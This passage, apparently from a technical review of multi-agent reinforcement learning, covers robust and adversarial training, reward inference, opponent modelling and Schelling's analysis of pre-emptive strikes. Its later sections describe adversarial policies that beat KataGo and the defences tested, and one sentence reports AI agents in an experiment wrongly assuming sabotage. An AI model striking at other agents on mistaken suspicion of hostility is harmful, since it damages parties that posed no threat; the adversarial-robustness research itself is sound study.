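In the predator-prey game, this guarantee only becomes useful after more than ten billion episodes. The game is played on a three-by-three grid, so it has 81 states, with four moves for each player and ten turns per episode. With fewer episodes, the bound is no better than 20 per episode, which regret can't exceed anyway because the theorem allows rewards only between −1 and 1.

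The learner did much better in the experiments than this suggests. Each move went in the intended direction 75% of the time, sideways 20% of the time, and backwards 5% of the time. The learner knew the rewards but not these probabilities, and tried to stay far from its pursuer. Over 50 runs, its regret stayed near zero against a pursuer that was learning in the same way. Its regret was lowest against a pursuer that used a form of fictitious play, and highest against one that knew the dynamics from the start. So an opponent that knows the dynamics better can exploit the learner's ignorance until the learner catches up.

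Both theorems average over the learner's prior, treating the true dynamics as a random draw from it. They therefore guarantee nothing for a learner whose prior assigns zero probability to the true dynamics.

### Players with wrong models

A *misspecified model* can't match the real situation however you set its parameters. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the NotPetya malware of 2017. Security researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, so many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. But its purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

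Their own method, which is also a chapter of Hammar's thesis, lets players act on models that may be wrong and keep adjusting them. The game resembles the earlier intrusion-response game, but the state is the number of compromised servers. Each turn, the attacker waits or tries to compromise another server. The defender waits or recovers all the servers at once, which interrupts service to customers. As before, the defender sees only alerts and the attacker sees everything.

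Each player has a list of possible models, called its *conjectures*, and assigns a probability to each. The models might differ in how often attacks succeed or in how many customers are using the network. The defender also has conjectures about the attacker's lookahead, meaning how many turns ahead the attacker plans. The attacker knows the defender's lookahead and conjectures. On each turn, the defender does the following.

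1. It observes the latest alerts and updates the probabilities of its conjectures by Bayes' rule.
2. It draws one model and one attacker lookahead at random, according to those probabilities.
3. It updates its belief about how many servers the attacker has compromised.
4. It works out what an attacker with that lookahead would do in that model.
5. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over its own lookahead, assuming that it will follow a simple base policy afterwards.

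The attacker goes through a similar process with its own list of models. Both players act as if the model they drew were true.

If the real parameters stay fixed, the players' probabilities concentrate on the conjectures that best fit what they observe, meaning those with the smallest average value of log(true probability / conjectured probability) over the observations. A player can therefore become certain of something false. Suppose a runner thinks that a meeting at the left door ends in capture either 20% or 50% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. The 20% conjecture fits better, and after a hundred meetings the evidence will typically favour it by about 200 to 1.

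If play settles, it settles into a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, where each player's policy is the best it can find given its conjectures and lookahead, and the conjectures are the best fit to the observations that those policies produce. This is weaker than the guarantee in a zero-sum game with known dynamics. Play may never settle, and if it does, the result may not be an equilibrium of the real game unless the best-fitting conjectures predict observations exactly as the truth would and both players look infinitely far ahead.

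Hammar and colleagues also bound how far a player's policy can be from the best one, assuming the player's conjectures predict the game correctly over its lookahead of ℓ turns. The policy's error is at most 2γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) times the base policy's. With γ = 0.9, this factor drops below 1 only when the player looks at least 29 turns ahead, and computing time grows exponentially with ℓ.

The convergence theorem also assumes that at least one conjecture gives every possible observation a nonzero probability. The method can handle observations that the player considered unlikely, but not ones it considered impossible. For example, if the blocker sees the runner disappear through what it thinks is a wall, all its conjectures give that observation probability zero, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero.

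The experiments used data from a replica of a network with 64 servers. When the defender was unsure whether the attacker looked one or two turns ahead, it settled on the right answer within 5 turns. When it was unsure whether there were 9 or 12 customers, it took 18 turns. If the number of customers changed every turn, its conjectures never settled. In one test, the defender's model was misspecified: every attack succeeded, but the highest success rate it considered was 80%. Its probabilities still concentrated on the best-fitting conjectures, as the theorem predicts. In the tests that measured this, the defender's losses rose as its conjectures got further from the truth.

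Hammar and colleagues also compared the method with the Snort detection system on the replica itself. Partway through, they changed how often traffic set off alerts, raising customers' share of high-priority alerts from 5% to 30%. The new method was among the best at both blocking the attacker and sparing customers, while each fixed Snort rule did well on only one of these. But the defender's list contained both of the real alert patterns, so the comparison tested adaptation to change rather than misspecification. The attacker also used a fixed policy of attacking every turn.

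The method took between 7 and 195 minutes to converge, depending on how many conjectures the defender had to consider. Ordinary fictitious play took about 4,800 minutes. Hammar and colleagues say these times aren't directly comparable, because fictitious play is meant to find a Nash equilibrium and assumes correct models and unlimited computation.

### Uncertainty as an opponent

A player can also guard against a wrong model by preparing for the worst model it considers possible. In a *robust Markov decision process*, each action in each state has a set of possible probability distributions over what happens next, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case. This is equivalent to a zero-sum game in which the agent picks an action and then an imaginary opponent, "nature", picks the distribution that hurts the agent most.

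Suppose the Mars rover's engineers think the chance of getting stuck on the detour could be as high as 0.3 on the first drive and 0.5 on the second, instead of 0.1 and 0.2. In the worst case, being at the first site is worth 0.5 × (−1 + 0.95 × 10) + 0.5 × (−3) = 2.75, and the detour is worth 0.7 × (−1 + 0.95 × 2.75) + 0.3 × (−3), or about 0.23. That is far below the original 4.1 but still above the slope's 0, so the rover should take the detour.

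In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) extend this to games with two real players who move simultaneously. In the zero-sum case, nature sides with the opponent, so the modeller can merge the two into one player, who first chooses the opponent's action and then the probabilities. This gives an ordinary zero-sum stochastic game. They proved that the game's value is the same whether nature commits before or after the players act, which lets their algorithm solve nature's part of the problem only once per update.

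In the two-door game, suppose the runner knows only that a meeting at the left door ends in capture between 1% and 10% of the time. The worst case for the runner is 10%, which makes the Shapley equation v = 1/(2 − 0.81v) and gives v ≈ 0.696. The runner should now go left with probability 0.696, which guarantees it a value of 0.696, compared with 0.625 under its old policy. If the true figure were 1%, a runner who knew this could guarantee 0.752. As the range widens, the policy becomes more cautious. If the runner allows for the possibility that capture at the left door is certain, it can guarantee only 0.5.

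This method allows for errors in the transition probabilities, but not for moves missing from the model. In He and Parker's work, every possible transition must have a probability above zero throughout its range, and every impossible one must stay impossible. A runner can use the method to prepare for a left door that is more dangerous than expected, but not for a door that isn't in the model.

In games that aren't zero-sum, nature has no obvious objective, so He and Parker have it minimise the players' total payoff. They also found that a pair of policies may be an equilibrium under some of the possible dynamics but not others, so there may be no pair that is an equilibrium under all of them.

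### Training against an adversary

Solving a robust game exactly is impractical for a walking robot because its state includes many continuous positions and speeds. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) instead trained a second agent to play the part of nature. They reasoned that errors in a simulator act much like extra forces. For instance, a floor with more friction than expected is like a push against the robot's feet.

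The adversary pushes on chosen parts of a simulated robot, such as its feet or torso, and its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. The robot trains for a while against a fixed adversary policy, then the adversary trains against a fixed robot policy, and the two keep alternating.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated robots. Adversarial training gave better average results than ordinary training on four of the robots, even when nothing pushed them during the test. The advantage was less clear among the best individual policies. The best adversarially trained policy scored 7% higher on one running robot and 8% higher on a walking one, tied on a balancing task, and scored about 1% lower on the other two. The larger benefit came when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the floor's friction after training. The adversarially trained policies usually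 handled these changes better.

The designer has to set a limit on how hard the adversary can push. A limit of zero reduces this to ordinary training, while one that is too high makes the robot fall every time and learn nothing, as Pinto and colleagues warned. Two methods from 2026 try to avoid this problem without simply lowering the limit.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty from the adversary's reward when the robot is in a risky state, such as leaning over or close to the ground, so that the adversary eases off. The adversary's reward is then no longer exactly the negative of the robot's, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum. They also train two estimates of each action's value to agree more closely, because adversarial pushes tend to make them diverge.

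To test the result, they froze each trained robot and trained a new adversary to defeat it. The table shows average scores and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Task | Wu and colleagues | Best earlier adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 300 ± 47 | 258 ± 50 |
| Hopper-Stand | 190 ± 191 | 153 ± 112 |
| Cheetah-Run | 310 ± 27 | 293 ± 42 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |

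The new method has the highest average on every task, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and five runs aren't enough to be confident about most of them. A comparison on Walker-Run is more informative, where making the adversary push harder in risky states gave much worse results than making it ease off.

In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) give the adversary a different goal, which is to maximise the robot's total cost divided by the total squared force the adversary uses. A harder push therefore helps the adversary only if it raises the cost by a larger proportion than the squared force. They compared this method with others on tasks where a cart has to balance a pole, with 20 training runs for each method.

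With two poles joined end to end and a steady sideways force of 4 units, the method's average cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for the next best method, by Pinto and colleagues. The poles fell in 8% of trials, while every other method in the main comparison failed in at least 54%. At 6 units, which was more than the adversary could use in training, the cost was 7.29 against 8.01, and the poles fell in 78% of trials. Training with random pushes also helped, but less than training against the learned adversary. At 2 units, it gave a cost of 2.54, compared with 0.62 for the new method.

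With a single pole, the new method did worse than ordinary training, both with no force (1.91 versus 0.61) and with a force of 6 units (34.1 versus 28.8). Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most where an unrestrained adversary would be most disruptive. A cart with one pole can recover fairly easily, so there is less to gain from restraining the adversary.

The adversary in all this work is a mathematical device for producing policies that are robust to a range of conditions. Friction has no goals, and designers model it as hostile only for this purpose. The designer also chooses how strong the adversary is and what it can do. In the 2026 methods, the designer also chooses when the adversary should hold back, whereas a real attacker who saw a robot stumbling would have good reason to push harder.

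These methods can still offer some protection against a real opponent, since a worst-case guarantee holds whatever the opponent's motives. But training against one learned adversary doesn't establish such a guarantee, because another might find a pattern of pushes that the first one missed. A guarantee against pushes also wouldn't cover an attacker that can make the robot fail by switching off its power.

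## Known rewards and the risk of misreading the other agent

The adversaries in robust training are hostile because a designer gave them that reward. With a real second agent, a player has to find out whether the agent is hostile. Setting R₂ = −R₁ assumes hostility from the start, so the player never has to work out what the other agent wants.

Assuming that R₂ = −R₁ is sometimes harmless. The rules of chess make the players' payoffs opposed, and the designers of AI debate try to do the same. A player choosing between doors can also make this assumption if it only wants a guaranteed minimum payoff, because a maximin policy guarantees that minimum whatever the other agent's motives are. In other cases, the assumption is a guess about the other agent, and a wrong guess can lead a player to attack an agent that was never a threat.

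### Inferring rewards from behaviour

A player could instead watch the other and look for rewards that would explain its behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) applies this method to stochastic games. The observer knows the game's dynamics and the probability with which each player chooses each action in every state, and assumes that both players follow maximin policies. A reward function fits if neither player could gain by switching to another action, a condition that can be written as a set of linear inequalities. Many reward functions usually fit, so the observer chooses the one it considered most probable before seeing the policies.

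They tested this on a version of Littman's soccer game in which players can also shoot from a distance. The observer inferred the rewards, used them to compute a maximin policy for a game where the ball changed hands less often, and played 10,000 rounds against a player who knew the true rewards. The table shows the percentage of decisive games the observer won. With a "structured" prior, the observer knows in advance that a shot's chance of success depends only on the shooter's position, and that all other actions earn the same in a given state.

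| Observer's initial guess at the rewards | Unstructured prior | Structured prior |
|---|---|---|
| Having the ball is good | 0.0 | 49.6 |
| The goals are somewhere along the end columns | 37.6 | 49.7 |
| The goals' exact squares | 37.6 | 49.2 |

A player with the true rewards won 50.0% of games, and one that moved at random won 22.8%. With the weakest prior, a player using the inferred rewards therefore did worse than one moving at random. With a structured prior, even a poor initial guess was good enough, which means much of the success came from what the observer already knew about soccer. Lin and colleagues also found that when the ball rarely changed hands, the players dribbled instead of shooting. The observer's estimates of the shooting chances then got worse, because watching players reveals little about options they don't use.

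Real players rarely follow exact maximin policies. In *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Wang and Klabjan (2018) assume only that the observed players are fairly good. Their algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, trains neural networks to play an equilibrium under it, and adjusts the function to shrink the gap between the networks' results and the observed players' results.

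The test was a chasing game on a five-by-five grid, with two predators on one side and two prey on the other. The predators' reward was minus the distance from the more isolated prey to its nearest predator. The observed players made a wrong move 5%, 10% or 20% of the time. The inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.65 to 0.68, while two earlier methods, including an adaptation of Lin and colleagues', never got above about 0.3. Predators trained on the inferred rewards did 10% to 13% worse than equilibrium predators.

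This took a lot of information. The algorithm knew the dynamics and saw 32,000 sequences of ten moves, or 320,000 observations in a game with 390,625 states. Wang and Klabjan also gave it a hint that the reward falls as the average distance between predators and prey grows. A defender facing an unfamiliar attacker is unlikely to have that much information.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle the question

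More data would not remove all the ambiguity. Setting every reward to zero makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines when players' behaviour is enough to determine their rewards. It assumes that players choose better actions more often but not always, with probabilities proportional to e^(η × expected payoff), where η measures how strongly a player favours the better actions. In a one-turn game with m actions for one player and n for the other, the two players' probabilities give m + n − 2 equations for m × n unknown payoffs. Rock, paper, scissors gives four equations for nine unknowns. The payoffs have a unique solution only if the observer already knows that they depend on a small enough number of features, and if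 the players' behaviour is varied enough to separate those features. Otherwise, the method returns a set of possible rewards.

The count also assumes that η is known. If it isn't, a player who cares a lot but chooses carelessly looks the same as one who cares little but chooses carefully. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates η together with the rewards but has to fix the overall size of the reward parameters in advance.

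*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that assuming a game is zero-sum helps an observer infer its reward. If the reward is also a sum of separate terms for each player's action, the observer can recover it up to an added constant.

But a player that doesn't know whether the other agent is hostile needs to check the assumption that the game is zero-sum. These methods all search for the payoff that two opponents are fighting over, so they will search for a reward function that makes the other agent an opponent even when it isn't one.

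In the two-door game, watching the other agent may do little to reveal whether it is trying to block the runner. The best blocker guards the left door with probability 0.760 on every turn, regardless of the runner's past moves. An agent that stands there 76% of the time because it likes the shade behaves identically. The runner's chances are the same against both, so it doesn't need to tell them apart while the game stays the same. But if someone locks the left door, the blocker will move to the right one, while the other agent may stay where it is.

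### Predicting actions instead of rewards

A player that only wants to choose a good response can predict the other agent's actions directly, without modelling its rewards. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Insua, 2018) defines the *Threatened Markov Decision Process* for this purpose. This model replaces the adversary's reward in a stochastic game with a belief p(b | s), the probability that the agent assigns to the adversary choosing action b in state s.

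The agent learns a value Q(s, a, b) for each pair of actions, as in minimax-Q. Where minimax-Q solves a matrix game, this agent averages over its belief,

Q(s, a) = Σ p(b | s) Q(s, a, b)

and picks the action with the highest average. To form the belief, Gallego and colleagues suggest *level-k* reasoning. A level-1 adversary treats the agent as if it didn't think strategically, and a level-2 agent predicts what a level-1 adversary would do.

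Ružejnikov and Guy (2026), in *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*, added a planning version, which computes values from a model of the dynamics. The agent predicts the other agent's action by counting its past actions and adding one imaginary observation of each possible action. If a blocker with two possible actions has guarded left on 7 of 10 turns, the agent puts the probability of left at 8/12, or about 0.67.

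They tested it on the Coin Game, in which two agents compete for two coins on a seven-by-seven grid. An agent wins by collecting both coins, and the game is a draw if each gets one. Moves go in the intended direction 70% of the time. A win earns a reward of 5, each step costs 0.1, and a loss carries no extra penalty, so the game isn't zero-sum. The table gives the planning agent's percentages of wins, losses and draws after 40,000 games, averaged over 1,000 runs.

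| Opponent | Dynamics known | Dynamics learned |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: go to the nearest coin | 16.8 / 12.9 / 70.3 | 5.0 / 16.1 / 78.9 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 40.6 / 1.4 / 58.0 | 26.9 / 4.1 / 69.0 |
| Q-learning with a belief about the opponent | 44.2 / 0.8 / 55.0 | 38.2 / 1.7 / 60.2 |

A planner that knew the opponent's fixed rule from the start won 18.5% of its games and lost 11.5%, so having to learn the opponent's habits hurt its results only a little. Having to learn the dynamics hurt them much more. The comparison with the fixed rule is somewhat unfair, because that opponent knew where the coins were and the planner had to find them. When Ružejnikov and Guy let the agents push each other, the planner that had to learn the dynamics lost 22.4% of its games against ordinary Q-learning, up from 4.1%.

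The method has weaknesses that these opponents didn't exploit. Its equation values future states as if the agent could see the adversary's move before choosing its own, although the two move simultaneously. Against a blocker who tosses a fair coin, the equation gives the two-door game a value of 1, but the runner can get at most 0.91. The agent also never randomises, so a blocker who keeps the same counts can predict which door the agent will pick.

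Counting also makes the agent slow to notice a change. Suppose a blocker guards left for 1,000 turns while the runner learns to go right, then guards right from then on. A runner that responds to its counts will keep going right until its estimate of the probability that the blocker guards left falls below 0.760, and the blocker will catch it more than 300 times in a row. The blocker gives up 1,000 wins to set this up, so it gains only if the later chases matter more. Ružejnikov and Guy assume that the adversary's behaviour eventually becomes stable, and suggest giving old observations less weight as a remedy.

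### Opponents that take no notice

Some agents get in another agent's way without responding to what it does. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024) studies *oblivious* opponents, which are neither hostile nor helpful. Such an opponent follows one of a known set of policies and sometimes switches between them at random, whatever the player does. The player sees the opponent's actions and uses Bayes' rule to update a belief about which policy is in use.

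In their version of rock, paper, scissors, one of the opponent's policies is to choose rock or paper with equal probability. A player who is sure of this can play paper, which wins half the time and ties otherwise. This averages 0.5 per turn, compared with 0 for the maximin policy.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues also used recordings of people assembling furniture and of 25 cataract operations. A robot assistant benefits from predicting which tool a surgeon will need next, and the surgeon isn't trying to fool it. Their method predicted the next step with up to 40% accuracy, even with more than 30 possibilities. A robot that treated the surgeon as an opponent trying to make the prediction fail would lose this advantage.

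But the belief covers only the policies on the list, so the method fails if the opponent does something that all of them rule out.

### Exploiting a prediction safely

*Opponent modelling* means predicting an adversary from prior knowledge and observations. In *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, Nashed and Zilberstein (2022) point out that nearly all work on it assumes that better predictions lead to better results, but few experiments measure those results. Exploiting a weakness immediately may be a mistake, because it can alert the opponent before a more valuable opportunity comes. A response that exploits an opponent can itself be exploited.

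The Coin Game agent acts on its belief as if it were true, while a maximin agent ignores its belief. *Safe opponent exploitation* is meant to combine the two approaches. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines it as play in which a player tries to profit from the opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing itself at least the value of the game on average.

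A player can hedge with a *restricted Nash response*. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the predicted policy with probability p and can do anything otherwise. Setting p = 0 gives the equilibrium policy, and p = 1 gives a best response to the prediction. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found that against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, p = 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the best response's exploitability.

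Their agent sets p as it plays. It does the following at intervals during a match.

1. It compares how often the opponent takes each kind of action with the equilibrium frequency, and counts a difference only when the statistical evidence puts it above a fixed margin.
2. It builds a cautious model of the opponent, using the smallest deviations that fit the evidence.
3. It computes a restricted response for some value of p.
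4. It calculates how much that complete policy would lose to the worst possible opponent, and plays it only if the loss is within a set budget.

The last step doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its expected loss over the budget. Against 24 scripted opponents, the agent gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waited for strong evidence before exploiting an opponent. An alternative that used the same model but mixed the equilibrium policy with a best response went about 14 times over budget.

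The budget applies to each hand, so the losses can add up. With a budget of 0.15 chips, an opponent that fooled the agent throughout an 800-hand match could take 120 chips more than the value of the game. The method also requires computing an exact worst case, which is feasible in Leduc but not in most real conflicts.

All of this measures safety against an opponent who wants the player to lose. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) allows for other motives by assuming that the opponent does as much harm as it can with some probability and otherwise acts in its own interest. The player then has to decide how likely the opponent is to be hostile, and that probability matters most when the player can do something irreversible.

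### Striking first

Suppose the runner in the two-door game can remove the other agent before the chase, but doing so lowers its payoff by 0.2. It then walks through a door unopposed and gets 0.8. If it waits instead, it expects 0.76 if the other agent is a blocker and gets 1 if the other agent has no interest in the doors.

| | Other agent is a blocker | Other agent has no interest in the doors |
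|---|---|---|
| Runner strikes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Runner waits | 0.76 | 1 |

Let h be the probability that the other agent is a blocker. Waiting is worth 0.76h + (1 − h) = 1 − 0.24h and striking is worth 0.8, so striking is better only if h is above 0.2/0.24, or about 0.83. A zero-sum model assumes h is 1, which makes striking the better choice. Compared with waiting, striking gains 0.04 if the other agent is a blocker and loses 0.2 if it isn't.

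Using the zero-sum model as a cautious standard doesn't avoid this mistake. When the runner is choosing a door, the maximin policy still gets 1 against a bystander, so caution doesn't reduce its reward. But when it is choosing whether to strike, the maximin choice is to strike, because striking has the better worst case, 0.8. The calculation also leaves out the loss to the agent that the runner removes, because in a zero-sum model that agent's only aim is to stop the runner, so it has nothing else to lose.

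The threshold depends on how dangerous the other agent would be if it were hostile. If a blocker could bolt both doors and hold the runner to 0, striking would be the better choice whenever h was above 0.2. A capable agent can therefore become a target even if it is probably harmless.

Being able to strike later makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the runner can try a door first and strike only if somebody blocks it on the left. Waiting is then worth 0.78 against a blocker and still 1 against a bystander, so striking at once is better only if h is above 0.91. A runner that starts out certain it faces a blocker (h = 1) sees no reason to wait for evidence. AI agents can make this kind of error too, and in one Anthropic experiment they assumed sabotage.

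### When each agent fears the other

So far the bystander has been passive. Suppose instead that there are two runners, each of which only wants to get through its own door. Either can strike first, which reduces its reward by 0.2. A runner that waits and is struck gets 0. If both strike, each loses 0.2 and has an even chance of getting through, so its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

| | Second agent waits | Second agent strikes |
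|---|---|---|
| First agent waits | 1, 1 | 0, 0.8 |
| First agent strikes | 0.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Neither agent wants to hurt the other, and both do best if both wait. But an agent that thinks the other will strike with probability above 0.4 does better by striking too. Both waiting and both striking are equilibria.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) analysed this problem in the context of nuclear war. He asked whether two rational players could reason their way into attacking because each fears what the other fears. In one of his examples, an armed householder meets an armed burglar, and each might shoot only because he expects the other to shoot out of fear.

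In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives each player some basic probability of attacking for no good reason. A player should attack if the odds of being attacked exceed the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. For the runner facing a possible blocker, this ratio is 0.2/0.04, or odds of five to one, which is the same probability threshold of 0.83. For the two runners, it is 0.2/0.3, or odds of two to three, which is a probability threshold of 0.4.

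His first answer is that fears about fears add no further reason to strike. Suppose each runner has a 10% chance of striking for no reason, and both know this. If the other runner otherwise waits, waiting is worth 0.9 and striking 0.75. Each can therefore see that the other has no good reason to strike. This assumes that they settle on the equilibrium they both prefer. If the chance of striking for no reason is high enough to make striking the better choice for even one runner, both strike.

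Two players can make each other increasingly afraid when they don't simply calculate and choose. A nervous householder becomes more likely to shoot as he gets more frightened, which makes the burglar more frightened and more likely to shoot too. Schelling shows that an imperfect warning system can have the same effect on rational players. A player who fears an attack sets its alarm to react to weaker evidence. This causes more false alarms, any of which may lead that player to attack. The other player is then in more danger and adjusts its own alarm.

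Suppose each runner's chance of striking is 0.05 plus half of the other's chance. Both chances then settle at 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1, twice the basic danger. If the fraction is nine tenths instead of half, they settle at 0.5. That is above the threshold of 0.4, so both runners have good reason to strike deliberately.

Small risks can also build up over time. Suppose the runners take turns, and each has a 5% chance of striking for no reason on its own turn. Over five of the other runner's turns, the chance that it strikes reaches 23%. An agent that strikes now gets 0.8 for certain, while waiting is worth at most 0.77. Schelling found that in a long enough game of this kind, whoever moves first attacks at once.

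Schelling's remedy is for players to make surprise attacks less likely to work, including their own. If better warnings turned half of all surprise strikes into even fights worth 0.3 to each runner, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.75. He argues that a player may even gain by paying to improve its rival's warning system. He compares the players to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for them. In a zero-sum game, protecting the opponent would never leave a player better off.

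## Whether trained agents reach the guarantee

In Go, one player's win is the other's loss, and both players see the whole board and know every legal move. Some policy guarantees the value of the game, but nobody can compute that policy, so programmers rely on *self-play*, in which an agent learns from games against copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs far stronger than any human. But beating humans doesn't show that a program has a maximin policy's guarantee, which covers every possible opponent.

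### Exploitability

The *exploitability* of a policy π₁ is the gap between the value of the game, v, and what the policy earns against the opponent that hurts it most:

exploitability(π₁) = v − min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

A maximin policy has an exploitability of 0, and every other policy has more. In the two-door game, the best possible guarantee is 0.760. A runner who tosses a coin is guaranteed only 0.5, so its exploitability is 0.26. A runner who always goes left is guaranteed nothing, so its exploitability is 0.76. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) measures exploitability for a pair of policies, by averaging how much an opponent could gain against each one by switching to a best response. This average is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

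Finding the worst opponent for one policy is much easier than solving the game. If the victim's policy π₁ is frozen, the attacker faces the dynamics

T′(s′ | s, a₂) = Σ π₁(a₁ | s) T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over the victim's actions, and the rewards average in the same way. This is a Markov decision process, so the attacker can use ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning and doesn't need to randomise. Littman trained his soccer challengers this way. A policy trained to make one particular opponent lose is called an *adversarial policy*.

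A trained attacker may not be the worst possible opponent, so its results give only a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack proves that the victim falls short of the guarantee, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker needed more training.

### Attacks on simulated robots and Go programs

In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots that had learned zero-sum contests by self-play. The adversaries won reliably, although their movements looked random. In such contests, an adversary can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's movements. The robots also performed below human level, so more capable agents might have resisted such attacks.

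Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

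The adversary trained only on its own moves from games against a frozen KataGo, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger versions with more search as the adversary's win rate rose.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when that could change the result, and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against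 KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. It still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

Both adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, yet both lose to amateurs. A single rating scale can't represent these results. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

These win rates give a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and each player is equally likely to move first. Two perfect players then average 1/2 each. A program that loses 97% of its games to some opponent therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

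### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to protect a Go program.

- **Training on examples.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions that the ring attack produces. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.
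- **A different network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer instead, and it reached professional level.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
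|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, December 2023 | New kind, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Examples, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Examples, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

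The defences made attacks harder, as the 4% result shows, but most of the attackers still needed little compute. The one that won without a ring used 6% as much compute as its victim's training, and the separately trained ring attacker used less than 5%. The last adversary in the nine-round series used 26%.

Defending against a fixed attack was easy. KataGo never lost to the original adversary after training on examples of its attack. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the defended KataGo, the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. In the nine-round experiment, each victim usually beat all the adversaries it had already met and then lost to the next one. To a human eye, the new rings differed only slightly from the old ones.

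### Why self-play fell short

Self-play can fail by cycling through the same policies. This happens in the two-door game if each player trains only against the other's latest policy. If the runner goes left, the blocker learns to guard left. The runner then learns to go right, the blocker learns to guard right, and the runner switches back to left. Every runner in this cycle is predictable and has an exploitability of 0.76. Choosing among them at random each turn makes left and right equally likely, which still leaves an exploitability of 0.26.

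Fictitious play avoids this by responding to everything the opponent has done so far, and idealised forms of self-play based on it provably converge to an equilibrium. Those proofs require best responses over the whole game, but a Go program learns only from positions that come up in its own games.

That limit seems to explain KataGo's weakness better than cycling does. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go* notes that rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data to learn to handle them. The commenter expects this to leave many separate flaws, and expects any one adversary to find one or two and stick with them. If so, patching the flaws that one adversary uses would leave most of the others in place, which is roughly what happened. Tseng and colleagues also think self-play is the likely remaining cause, since changing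 the network didn't help, but they did not test this directly.

The attacks are strong evidence that self-play does not reliably reach equilibrium, even when it produces superhuman play. They don't count against the zero-sum model of Go, because the adversaries played legal moves in a game with opposed payoffs. The runner, by contrast, escaped through a door that the blocker's model left out. In theory, any policy that is not maximin does worse than the value of the game against some opponent, and KataGo met such opponents.

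Some later work has tried to improve self-play by pulling the learning policy towards a reference policy, such as uniformly random play or a running average of the learner's past policies. This dampens cycles. *GARIP* (2026) tests a running-average reference on Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex by freezing each trained policy and training a new attacker against it. The reference helped in games where plain self-play cycles, but could do harm elsewhere. In one comparison over 2,048 games, the plain self-play policy beat the GARIP policy by 59% to 40%.

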